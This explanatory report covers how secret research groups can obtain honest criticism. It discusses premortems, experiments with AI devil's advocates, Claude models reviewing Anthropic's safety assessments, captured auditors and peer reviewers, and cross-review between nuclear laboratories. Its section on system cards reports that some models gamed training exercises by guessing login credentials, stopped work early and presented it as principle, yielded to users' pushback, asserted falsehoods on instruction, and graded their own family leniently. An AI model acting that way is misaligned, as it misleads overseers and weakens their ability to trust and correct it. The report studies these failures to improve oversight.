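All six researchers presumably joined the project because they think that lying leaves a recognisable trace inside a model. If it doesn't, the detector will fail whatever training data they choose. The premortem gives them some chance of noticing this, because even a believer has to explain the failure. But the team then chooses the most worrying reasons using the same beliefs that led it to the plan. EFCOG suggests giving each person three sticky notes to place on the three risks that concern them most. In a team of six, a flaw that worries only one member would get one vote out of 18. To protect such objections, a manager could ask about reasons that got a single vote from someone who feels strongly, as well as those with the most votes.

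The team would also be unlikely to ask whether a different project would have been better. The detector might work as planned while another group solved the same problem with fewer resources by changing how it trained its models. Huston's investors consider whether better science elsewhere could undermine a company, but they can look at the market, whereas a closed research group may have rivals whose work is as secret as its own.

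A premortem also reveals little about the harm a successful project could cause. Suppose the detector passes every test, and the company then releases a more dangerous model because it trusts the alarms. None of the five stories covers this, since the manager told everyone to assume the project had failed. The manager could run a second round in which everyone assumes that the detector works but the team regrets building it.

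EFCOG recommends inviting "wild card" members, experienced people who have no direct connection to the project and usually challenge the status quo. A closed group can often find one in another department without revealing the plan to outsiders. In the example, a colleague who builds products might ask who would read 10,000 alarms a day. But someone from the same company may still share its assumption that it should build the model.

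The later reviews at Savannah River, which found the remaining 26% of registered risks, used guide lists and standard risk topics. A research group could likewise compile a list from published accounts of failed projects and go through it after the premortem. This would draw on some outside experience without showing outsiders the plan, although it would cover only failures that had already happened and that someone had been willing to describe.

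## Experiments with AI models as the critic

A human critic has to be told a group's secret plan, but a language model running on the group's own computers can criticise the plan without anyone new learning of it. A group that uses another company's model over the internet loses some of this advantage, because it has to send that company the plan. Researchers have mostly tested AI critics on small decisions made by strangers, while Anthropic has used its models to review drafts of its own safety assessments.

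### Devil's advocates in human groups

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Groups of people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw a recommendation from a program called RiskComp, and discussed the case with the others before the group decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on unrepresentative data. It was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% for Black defendants with few earlier offences, whom the training data left out.

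In some groups the AI devil's advocate argued against RiskComp's recommendation, and in others against the majority's opinion. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout. When it argued against RiskComp throughout, groups became better at judging when to follow RiskComp, mainly in cases that resembled the training data. When it argued against the majority, it did not significantly change how well groups used RiskComp. This is discouraging for a closed group, because its critic would have to challenge the members' own opinion.

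People who debated with the most helpful version made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Cosier's students made the opposite mistake and overrated conflicting advice, so staff opinion is a poor guide to an AI critic's value too.

A newer model did better in an experiment by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile problem like the one in Schulz-Hardt's 2006 experiment, this time with three candidates for a faculty job. In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the text chat and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, it sent that intervention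 as a message, either to the whole group or privately to one member. Its only information about the candidates came from the chat.

| Condition | Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | Private facts about the best candidate that members shared, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| AI messages to individuals | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| AI messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

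The improvement is large, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the devil's advocate, since the same groups also received summaries and prompts. Some of it may have come from the AI helping two members who were already right persuade the third, rather than from better judgment. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with either kind of AI help. Groups that received private messages did not share significantly more private facts than groups without AI, yet they succeeded just as often as groups that received public messages.

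The task was also easier than a closed group's because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started with a disagreement. Córdova and colleagues suggest making the task harder by having everyone start with the same wrong favourite. Groups that started this way rarely succeeded in Schulz-Hardt's experiment, and a closed group that agrees about its agenda may be in the same position.

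### Speaking for a junior member

An AI critic could also help someone who disagrees but is afraid to say so. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, a model posted its own counterarguments after every eight turns, usually as questions. In another, the junior could also send the model an objection privately. The model paraphrased the objection and posted it as its own, so the seniors could not tell which of the model's comments came from the junior.

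When the model made its own counterarguments, people found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied. The private channel led juniors to take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that relaying objections in this way may lead groups to discount human dissent. A sincere objection then looks like an assigned one, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that people take assigned objections less seriously. The junior may also have to watch colleagues dismiss her idea as something a machine was told to write. The researchers compared how people experienced the discussions, so their results do not show whether either method led to better decisions.

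In an earlier paper from the same team, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said that the AI devil's advocate made disagreeing feel less lonely. Another thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the effort and decide without AI. Feeling less alone may still help a closed group if it encourages the junior member to state the objection herself, because her colleagues would then know that somebody believed it.

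*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes an experiment with a bot that added arguments a discussion had missed. The researchers introduced it as an ordinary participant, a moderator, an AI participant or an AI moderator. It broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. A closed group therefore has little reason to disguise its AI critic, although a wider range of arguments does not guarantee a better decision.

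### Reviewing research

One of the largest trials of AI in scientific reviewing took place at ICLR 2025, an AI conference that received 11,603 submissions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a system built on language models that gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, with the aim of making fewer reviews uninformative. The researchers selected these reviews at random so that they could measure the feedback's effect. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback. Reviewers could ignore it, and it played no part in acceptance decisions.

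The model therefore worked as an editor for human reviewers and did not judge the papers. A closed group could copy this by having a model check whether its human critic's objections are specific enough to answer. That would make a good critic's objections clearer, but the group would still need a human to raise them.

Judging a plan is harder. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes a step toward this, in which an AI agent argues with novice interaction designers about their proposals. But a novice's proposal probably has more obvious flaws than an agenda that specialists have worked on for years.

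A closed group could run its own test using old plans with known results. If the group never published those results, a model from another developer is unlikely to have learned them in training. The group could give the model pairs of old plans, one that worked and one that failed, and ask which failed. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

Asking the model to find flaws in each plan separately would be a worse test, because it will nearly always find some. Suppose half of all plans are seriously flawed, and the model reports a serious flaw in 90% of those and in 80% of the sound ones. Its objection then raises the chance of a serious flaw only from 50% to 53%. The test with pairs would also be imprecise, since good plans sometimes fail through bad luck and a small group may have only a dozen old plans.

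### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's safety assessments

AI companies often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards for at least four Claude releases include another Claude model's critique of the alignment section, which assesses whether the new model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, staff gave the reviewing model, Mythos 5, a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, where employees had discussed the tests. They asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out important concerns, and requested a short summary for publication. They also told it not to disclose competitively sensitive information or draw undue attention to ways of misusing the technology.

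Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes another such review, as does the earlier card for Opus 4.8. The website AllThings.How reports a similar review of Opus 4.7.

| Models assessed | Reviewer | Main objections | Anthropic's published response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Staff wrote the assessment under time pressure; questions remained about whether the model could tell it was being tested; evidence from internal use was thinner than for some earlier models | Broadly agreed |
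| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No test looked specifically for a model that games its training; the card did not fully connect its evidence that the model stops work early and presents this as a matter of principle | Agreed that better measurements of gaming would be ideal; reported no change |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Mythos 5 | The draft did not discuss how the model directs other AI agents; it understated how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them | Found the review broadly reasonable; planned new tests |
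| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Mythos 5 | The draft did not separately describe two incidents that staff had grouped with a reported one; it omitted a borderline test result and some known gaps in the tests | Defended the omissions; reported no change |

The Opus 5 review had the most visible effect. It ends, "We made revisions in response to this review," but neither the review nor Anthropic's comment on it lists the revisions. The model also wrote the review in the company's voice, so that sentence is weak evidence of what staff changed. Anthropic did promise to analyse settings with several AI agents and to develop new measures of overconfidence. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged in the September card that its automated audit still had relatively thin coverage of scenarios with several agents, though that is not long to build new tests. Both cards are public,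 so outsiders can follow what happens to this objection.

In September, Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' approval to describe the two incidents. It added that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to measure well, and that the borderline result could have been due to chance. These may be good reasons. But even where the company changed nothing, readers learned how staff had grouped the incidents only because the review mentioned it.

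Anthropic asked a much narrower question than a review of a research agenda would. The reviewing model mainly compared the draft with employees' messages to each other, which is a good way to find out whether a company is telling the public less than it knows. But if every employee had overlooked a danger, it would not appear in the Slack channels. In the vaccine group, a similar review would confirm that the written plan matched the members' beliefs, including any mistaken belief about the protein. The objection about gaming in the Opus 4.8 review came closer to criticising the research itself, because it pointed to a test the company did not have.

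The reviewer, Mythos Preview, was also far from independent, since Anthropic trained it, wrote its instructions and chose what to publish. A second review by the same model may add very little. Anthropic found that unless staff told the model to avoid its earlier reviews, it looked up its review for Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one for Opus 4.8.

### A critic told to object, or inclined to agree

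Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any group member in an awkward position. But they instructed the model to object, which makes it an assigned dissenter. People may well be even more dismissive of the model than of a human devil's advocate, since it would have produced the opposite argument if asked. A model does have some advantages over an appointed colleague, because it has no social standing to lose and can produce a detailed argument for a view that nobody in the room holds.

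Instead of ordering a model to object, a group can ask it a neutral question, as Anthropic did. Mythos 5 could have answered that the draft had no important faults, so its objections were more informative than ordered ones would have been. But a model asked a neutral question can also approve a bad plan, and models tend to agree with their users. According to Anthropic, when a user pushed back on something Opus 5 knew to be right, Opus 5 gave in more often than two other recent Claude models, though less often than the rest. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low.

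If a director argues with the model until it withdraws an objection, the model may be yielding to her persistence and not to a better argument. To guard against this, a group could save the model's first answer before anyone replies, and have someone other than the plan's author write the question. It could also ask one copy of the model for the best case against the plan and another for the best case in favour, then let people compare the two. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's paired advocates, although the copies don't need bonuses to argue their sides.

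### Shared blind spots

Running more copies of the same model is easy, but extra reviewers add little if they all make the same mistakes. The title of a 2026 paper states its main finding: *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. A panel of models could therefore seem unanimous about a plan that would have divided a human committee.

The problem is worse when the critic comes from the same developer as the work it reviews. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, points out that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic acknowledged this risk for one test, in which Opus 4.7 graded Opus 4.8, but doubted that the grader's biases explained much of Opus 4.8's high score. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos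 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

Using models from several developers should reduce this bias. The Opus 4.8 card includes such a comparison. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran it on 346 scenarios, with judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 still appeared to be the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly every measure, so its good results did not depend on Claude judges alone. The three judges may share some blind spots, though, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

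A critic may also be too weak for the job. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered through manual review that some of its computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. A later audit found that about half of these exercises encouraged some form of cheating or left an opening for it. The company had checked the exercises for such loopholes before using them, but with older models that could not find some of the tricks. It had also not rechecked old exercises after improving its tests. A model that finds nothing wrong with a plan may therefore just be less capable than the researchers who wrote it.

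A closed AI company would learn most from a model built by a rival, but it could not send a secret agenda to the rival's servers. It could instead download a model that another developer has released freely and run it privately. Such a model might be weaker than the company's own, but Anthropic found that weaker models discovered more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions.

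## Field data on critics chosen or paid by those they judge

A favourable review by a company's own AI model will not reassure many outsiders. Outside human reviewers look more independent, but a closed group usually chooses them, pays them and gives them access to its files. The same arrangement is common in pollution control, accounting and scientific publishing, where researchers have measured some of its effects.

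### How a reviewer comes to side with the group

Capture can start with the choice of reviewer. If the vaccine group picks a virologist who has always believed that the virus cannot alter the protein, she will give a sincere, favorable verdict without any pressure.

Paying a reviewer who started out neutral gives the group influence over them, and the prospect of future work may matter more than the current fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

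Some reviewers hope for a job with the group they review instead of another contract, and others depend on the group for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. Studies of capture cover money, selection and personal ties more than access or job prospects, so the size of these last two effects is mostly a guess.

Friendship and long contact bias a reviewer more slowly. A reviewer who spends months with the vaccine group will probably come to like some of the staff. She may also start to take the protein's stability for granted, because everyone she talks to does. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Changing a reviewer's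 incentives can stop her from knowingly shading a report, but it may not help if she has sincerely adopted the group's view, because she doesn't know that there is anything to correct.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on hired reviewers, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

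The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

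The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, choosing those plants at random. The change had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.
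4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

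Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. Under the new system, false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

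Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group had a large influence on it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did because the regulator read them and could punish the worst offenders. If a reviewer reports only to the leaders of a closed group, even an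 honest report may have no such effect.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a re-check at one of those plants, which suggests that the fear of another re-check had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

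### Reviewers whom authors suggest

Many scientific journals ask authors to suggest reviewers for their papers. Editors use some of these suggestions and find other reviewers on their own, so researchers can compare what the two kinds of reviewer wrote about the same paper.

Schroter, Tite and colleagues, in *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication* (2006), compared reviewers suggested by authors with those chosen by editors, using 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten medical journals. Wager, Parkin and Tamber, in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (2006), made the same comparison with 100 pairs of reviews, one from each kind of reviewer. In both studies, raters who did not know who had chosen the reviewer scored each review from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether it discussed the paper's methods and supported its comments with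 evidence. The average scores were almost the same, but reviewers suggested by authors recommended rejection only about half as often. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports...* (2015), also found similar quality and greater leniency in 800 reports from three journals.

Two larger datasets show what happened to the papers. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts at the journal PLOS ONE. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* covers more than 35,000 submissions to 37 of AIP's journals between January 2024 and June 2025.

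| Study | Reviewers who recommended rejection (authors' choice / editors' choice) | Papers accepted (all reviewers suggested by authors / none) | Quality of the authors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | 13% / 24% | Not compared | No significant difference |
| Wager and colleagues | 10% / 23% at first review | Not compared | No significant difference |
| Acuna and colleagues | Not given as a percentage; authors' choices more favourable | 89% / 67% | Slightly lower, but the editors who rated the reviews knew who had chosen the reviewer |
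| AIP Publishing | 12% / 18% | 89% / 61% | Not reported |

The acceptance rates exaggerate the effect of leniency because they compare different papers. Editors may rely more on authors' suggestions when a paper already looks strong. In the PLOS ONE data, reviewers suggested by authors scored papers 0.36 points higher on a scale that ran from rejection to acceptance in one-point steps. When Acuna and colleagues compared reviewers of the same paper, the difference fell to 0.22. AIP Publishing's 28-point gap in acceptance percentages is therefore a worse measure of leniency than its six-point gap in recommendations to reject, which also comes from comparing reviewers of the same paper.

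Much of this leniency probably comes from authors picking sympathetic reviewers. Reviewers at Wager's journals were not told who had suggested them, so few can have been returning a favour. Fear of offending authors doesn't explain it either, since Kowalczuk and colleagues found just as much leniency at a journal that hid reviewers' names from authors as at a similar one that revealed them. Schroter and colleagues found a larger gap at the BMJ, where authors learned their reviewers' names, but warned that other features of the journal might be responsible.

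Authors also seem to know whom to avoid. PLOS ONE let them name people they did not want as reviewers, but editors occasionally used one anyway. In the 42 cases where an unwanted reviewer and an editor's choice reviewed the same paper, the unwanted reviewer scored it 0.8 points lower, more than three times the gap between authors' and editors' choices. A closed group that never picks a friend but quietly leaves out its harshest critics could therefore still get a very lenient review.

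The leniency is milder than in the earlier made-up Bayes' rule example, where the friendly reviewer objected 39% as often as the independent one. The corresponding figure is 43% for Wager's reviewers at first review, about 55% for Schroter's and 67% for AIP Publishing's. However, the value of a friendly endorsement depends on whether the missing rejections would have fallen on bad papers or good ones, which the journal data do not show.

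Editors seem to allow for some of the leniency. In Schroter's study, the authors' choices were more favourable on 75 of the 106 papers where the two kinds of reviewer disagreed, and editors rejected 45 of those 75. At two of Kowalczuk's three journals, the other reviewers' recommendations predicted the final decision better than those of the authors' choices. Wager and colleagues found that the gap had disappeared by the final stage, after authors had responded to the comments, when 65 of the authors' choices and 66 of the editors' recommended acceptance. A funder who sees only one review from a closed group has no second review to compare it with and no revised version to read.

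Leaders of a closed group can therefore expect comments from a reviewer they chose to be roughly as good as those from one they didn't, but outsiders should discount a chosen reviewer's verdict. The comments may also differ in quality more than the scores suggest, because the raters judged how thorough and constructive a review was, not whether it had found the paper's worst flaw. Two reviews of the vaccine agenda could both score 4 out of 5 even if only one mentioned that the virus might alter the protein.

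*Peer review and the publication process* reports that letting authors name reviewers has also led to scandals over fabricated reviews, and that some journals have dropped the practice. PLOS ONE no longer asks authors to suggest reviewers.

### What hired reviewers privately believe

The auditors in Gujarat must often have known their numbers were false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether working for a client also changes what people believe when they are trying to be accurate.

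The study's first participants were 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five difficult cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but nobody's income depended on their answers, and the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form announced a study of "Auditor independence and bias".

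In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible and offered $3 if they came within $3 million of a figure set by experts. The experts' figure was $14 million. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

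If the agents had only been telling their clients what they wanted to hear, their private valuations should have been much closer together. The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. A reviewer's sincere assurance that she has allowed for her conflict of interest is therefore weak evidence that she has.

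Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in the client's gains, and some could earn more if the client chose to give them further business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee favoured their own side. Those hoping for more business were less likely to endorse the client's valuation unchanged, but the changes they suggested usually favoured the client even more.

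A third experiment with another 112 people used only fixed fees and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them but exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million for the sellers' agents and $11.3 million for the buyers'. How well agents knew their clients made no significant difference, though those who never met them seemed somewhat less biased.

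These experiments had only 56 agents each, or about nine for every combination of side and condition, so they could easily have missed a real effect of pay or friendship. A few minutes of conversation is also very different from years of shared work. The effect of simply being on someone's side is much better established, which suggests that a fixed fee is not enough to make a reviewer neutral. The fee removes a reason to lie, but a reviewer who regards the group as a client may still see its agenda from the group's point of view.

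### The case for reviewers who know the group's field

Schroter and colleagues suggested that the leniency may be innocent, because authors choose experts who can see why the work matters. Reviewers chosen by editors may be less interested in the topic, or even keen to see the paper rejected. If so, the lenient verdict could be the more accurate one. Soares similarly complained that outsiders had read MIRI's papers without grasping what the research was for.

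Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health and found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of expertise were at least as large as the harm from bias, so an agency that insisted on impartial reviewers might fund worse research.

But the agency appoints those reviewers, not the applicants, so Li's result supports using people who know the field, not letting the group pick them. Expertise also doesn't always make reviewers lenient. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers whose own work was closer to the applicant's judged the application more harshly. If the same holds for journals, the leniency of reviewers chosen by authors must come from something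 other than expertise, such as sympathy with the authors' approach.

How well the reviewer knows the people involved seems to matter more. In Spain, the state used to draw the members of academic promotion committees at random, so some candidates happened to know their evaluators. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) found that knowing an evaluator raised a candidate's chances. When the evaluator was the candidate's doctoral adviser, colleague or co-author, bias outweighed anything useful the evaluator knew. With more distant acquaintances, the useful information seems to have outweighed the bias. The 2012 draft reported that candidates promoted with the help of a weak connection later published more than other promoted candidates, while those promoted through a strong one had a worse record.

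The best reviewer for the vaccine group might therefore be a virologist who has met its members at conferences but never worked with them. Such people are scarce in a small secret field, because almost everyone with the right knowledge has been a colleague, student or rival of the people under review.

### Axon's ethics board

Reviewers can keep their independence and still be overruled. Axon, the US company that makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board of 12 outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. In June 2022, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to station Taser-armed drones in schools. According to Fortune (2022), if the Taser failed to stop an attacker, the drone could ram the person.

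The board had urged Axon not to rush. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith not to go public before consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Smith went ahead anyway and argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman described this as "jumping over the head of the board". He saw no need to hurry, since Axon could not have had a product ready for a couple of years.

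Within a week of the announcement, nine of the 12 members resigned. They had known their role was only advisory, and Axon had rejected their advice before. They also wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that for a time they had influenced some of the company's decisions. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that the company stopped work on the drone as they left.

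These critics were evidently not captured on this issue, even though the company had invited them to advise it. Their objection was also stronger evidence than the same objection from a long-standing opponent of Tasers, for the reason given in Calvert's model. But the company, which had promised to consult them, made the announcement despite their private advice. It changed course only once the dispute was public, although the press coverage and general outcry may have mattered as much as the resignations. A confidential reviewer would have much less leverage if her nondisclosure agreement forbade her to say why she was leaving.

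Resigning also has a drawback, since it removes the critics who disagree. Smith said Axon would keep seeking diverse perspectives. By September 2023, The Markup reported, Axon had bought a maker of military drones, and the nine members who had objected to armed drones were no longer there to advise on the purchase.

### Remedies

Only the Gujarat reforms have been tested in a randomised field experiment, and they were tested only as a package. The evidence for other remedies, or for parts of the package on their own, is weaker.

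| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the reviewer | Part of the Gujarat package; journal editors' choices are also less lenient than authors' |
| A common pool pays a fixed fee | Part of the package; in the laboratory, a fixed fee alone left agents biased |
| A second team re-checks a random sample | Part of the package; tentative signs of a separate effect |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Part of the package in its second year; reported pollution jumped when they began |
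| A limit on years with one client | Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented widespread false reports |
| Mixing the group's choices with independent ones | AIP Publishing recommends it for journals; effect on the accuracy of decisions unknown |
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | US law requires auditors to do this; some researchers think it may backfire |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depend on each other. If a pool pays the fee but plants still choose their auditors, plants will look for a lenient one. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to cover the work. A higher fee without re-checks gives the auditor money he can simply keep or hand back to the plant. A closed group that paid its reviewer in advance and changed nothing else should not expect anything like an 80% drop in false reports.

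The three-year limit failed for a similar reason. The plant also chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still brought auditors work. Fixed terms are more promising when someone else appoints the successor and the group cannot dismiss a reviewer early. Plants in the Gujarat experiment could not dismiss their assigned auditors, but the researchers did not test this protection separately. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission called for companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform of auditing did not require it.

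Disclosure is much easier to introduce. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors who learn of a conflict of interest cannot accurately allow for it, and that disclosing it might make auditors more biased. They called for structural changes instead.

A group of secret laboratories could copy much of the Gujarat system. Each could pay into a pool run by a funder or government office, which would assign reviewers drawn from a list of people cleared to see the work. The draw would help only if the list were long enough. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but perhaps five people outside the vaccine group are qualified and cleared to judge its agenda, and some of them may hope to work there.

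Re-checks are harder to apply to research review. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within a fortnight, but it can't measure whether a six-year programme will succeed. Paying two reviewers a bonus for agreeing would only encourage each to guess the other's opinion, much as employees guess the boss's in Prendergast's model.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, and a reviewer may need even longer to understand a research agenda. But a longer term also gives the reviewer more time to make friends in the group and adopt its assumptions. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how long is too long, because its auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

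## Case histories of review inside secret government research

Almost everyone qualified to judge nuclear weapon designs works in the secret programme that produces them. The US government has dealt with this shortage of critics mainly by building a second weapons laboratory to compete with the first and by giving a group of university scientists security clearances to review the work of both. NASA, the US space agency, does mostly open research, but it has a formal rule against putting a project's supporters on the panel that reviews it.

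### Two laboratories that check each other

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government founded a rival at Livermore, in California. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore's charter was to work on designs that differed from those at Los Alamos, partly to reduce the risk of blind spots. The physicist Edward Teller and others also thought that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb.

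Each laboratory thus gained critics it had not picked. Livermore's designers actually preferred a different approach, unlike a devil's advocate, and gained prestige and work if it turned out better.

During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions, and nuclear tests showed whose designs worked. Livermore's first few designs failed. The laboratories reviewed each other's work less often than they do now, but in one famous case Livermore had developed and begun to test a concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible. That review is close to what a critic of a research agenda should do, because it ruled out a whole line of work. However, the National Academies describe the case in only one sentence and do not say how soon Livermore gave up the idea.

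The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and its nuclear weapons laboratories came to rely on review instead. According to the National Academies, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each take part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal.

Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work most thoroughly through a process that their directors and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, set up in 2008. For each weapon that one laboratory is responsible for, a team at the other builds its own computer model and assesses the issues that the first laboratory's director specifies. The team reports directly to that director, who considers its findings and the reply from the first laboratory's designers before writing a yearly letter on the state of the weapons. The U.S. Code gives independent evaluators access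 to all surveillance and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile. It also requires each director to have a red team that includes experts from both other laboratories.

The two laboratories use different computer codes and different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. Each becomes more confident when their results agree, and the teams look for the reason for any difference. Agreement is good evidence only if their mistakes are unrelated. Some observers worry that the laboratories are becoming less independent, because staff move between them and officials encourage the laboratories to share codes.

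Full duplication also takes a lot of work. In 1996 and 1997, separate teams from the two laboratories began a multiyear assessment of one warhead, the W76, examining its design and its whole test history. The laboratories did not repeat the exercise and instead used smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome.

### What the reviewers caught, and what rivalry cost

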